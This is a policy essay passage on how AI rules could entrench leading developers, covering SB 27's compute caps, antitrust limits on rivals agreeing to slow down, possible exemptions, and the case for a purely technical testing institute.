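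SB 27, a California bill introduced on 8 December, has a still higher threshold. It would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). From April 2027, these developers could use only a set percentage of their compute for frontier research and would have to wait before using a new model to automate that research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors.

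A start-up would be exempt and have no compliance costs. However, a cap set as a percentage favours whoever has the most chips. Under a hypothetical 30% cap, based on Epoch AI's fleet estimates for December 2025, OpenAI could use about 523,000 H100-equivalents for research and SpaceXAI about 185,000. Without the cap, SpaceXAI could try to catch up by using 60% of its compute for research, or 369,000. The cap would prevent this and keep OpenAI's lead at nearly three to one. A cap in absolute numbers of chips would avoid this problem, but it would be harder on the largest developers and easier to challenge as arbitrary.

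Exemptions for small companies also do little for open-weight models, several of which come from well-funded developers. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them, monitor for misuse or enforce a waiting period on other people's use. A law that required any of these would in effect ban the release of the strongest open models, whoever made them. Those models put more pressure on the leading companies' prices than small American start-ups do. There may be good safety reasons for such a law, but OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit from it commercially.

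The charge of regulatory capture is weak against Amodei's plan if Congress sets a high threshold, but stronger against rules that cover open weights or limit research in proportion to fleet size. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the possibility that the companies want regulation to block new competitors. Lawmakers can guard against this by having somebody other than the leading developers choose the thresholds. The voluntary accord that Zuckerberg reportedly drafted does worse on this point than most of the bills.

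### When rivals agree to slow down

Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks has also asked why AI companies need Washington's permission to slow down. A single company doesn't need permission, and Anthropic has promised to delay one pretraining run by six weeks while its other research continues. Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A company that delayed for longer would lose customers if its rivals carried on, so each has a reason to wait for the others. But companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law.

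American, European and British law all prohibit competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. A promise not to release a better model before March, or to use fewer chips for research, restricts output in much the same way as a promise to make less steel. The prohibition also covers agreements to limit technical progress. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although the companies had not fixed a price.

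Good intentions are a poor defence under US antitrust law. An American engineers' association banned its members from bidding on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is dangerous. Informal encouragement from officials is not a reliable defence either. In 1940 the court held that oil companies could not excuse price fixing by showing that people in government had known about and approved it.

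European law is somewhat more flexible. An agreement can escape the ban if it improves products or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition. The Commission once accepted an agreement between washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, partly for its environmental benefit. An AI slowdown would be harder to justify. It would deliberately delay technical progress, its main benefit would be a lower risk of disaster for everyone rather than a better product for customers, and all the leading developers would need to take part.

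Many forms of cooperation between AI companies carry fairly low antitrust risk. Companies can publish safety research, use the same tests, warn each other about an attack, and lobby together for a law that slows them all down, which American antitrust law protects. The risk grows when they exchange release dates or plans for new clusters. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 that developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. In one version, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if one fails. Developers would need careful legal advice on such a scheme, because the auditor could become a channel for coordination between rivals.

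Several exemptions are available or on the table:

- Anthropic asked American regulators in 2023 for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the antitrust laws allow. Guidance would reduce uncertainty, but it can't make an unlawful agreement lawful.
- The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors. The president must find a threat to national defence, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work.
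- British ministers can exclude an agreement from competition law for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy. They did this for supermarkets during the Covid pandemic.

A legal waiting period like Amodei's would make an exemption unnecessary, since the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal. This is probably the better solution because it leaves the decision with a government that voters can remove and binds developers that would never have joined an agreement.

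Until Congress acts, a narrow antitrust exemption might be worth having for emergencies. It could let companies agree to a delay of a few weeks after a specific test result, with competition officials present and no discussion of prices, customers or staff. A broad exemption for "pacing" would be dangerous. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what the word means in practice, and companies could use the ambiguity to protect their market shares.

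### The case for a purely technical institute

Some of these designs would turn a testing body into a regulator, which could make developers less willing to share their models. Developers give the British institute access to unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards, partly because it can't fine them or use what it learns in a merger case. An institute with a say over chip contracts would also receive more lobbying and legal letters, and its engineers would spend more time answering them.

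Competition work also needs different people. The institute's hundred or so technical staff know how to break into a model, but not how to define a market or defend a decision on appeal. If the institute had to promote both safety and competition, it would sometimes have to choose between them. It might go easier on a dangerous model because the developer was OpenAI's only serious rival. Even if it didn't, critics might suspect that it had, and trust its test results less.

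Air safety offers a precedent. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes its findings, but it can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration makes those decisions. The investigators can therefore criticise the regulator as well as the airlines, and people have less reason to suspect them of covering up their own mistakes.

A narrow mandate works well only if the law protects it, and the testing bodies lack that protection. Investigators at the safety board have a legal right to inspect wreckage and demand records. The British institute had no such right when it lost access to Mythos 5.1, and the American centre couldn't publish freely when officials told it to stop.

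An institute could therefore stay technical and still have a right to access models, a right to publish and a duty to answer the competition authority's questions. It would take measurements and leave decisions to other bodies. Giving it power over cloud contracts as well would add little in Britain, where the CMA has most of the necessary powers and has so far chosen not to use them.
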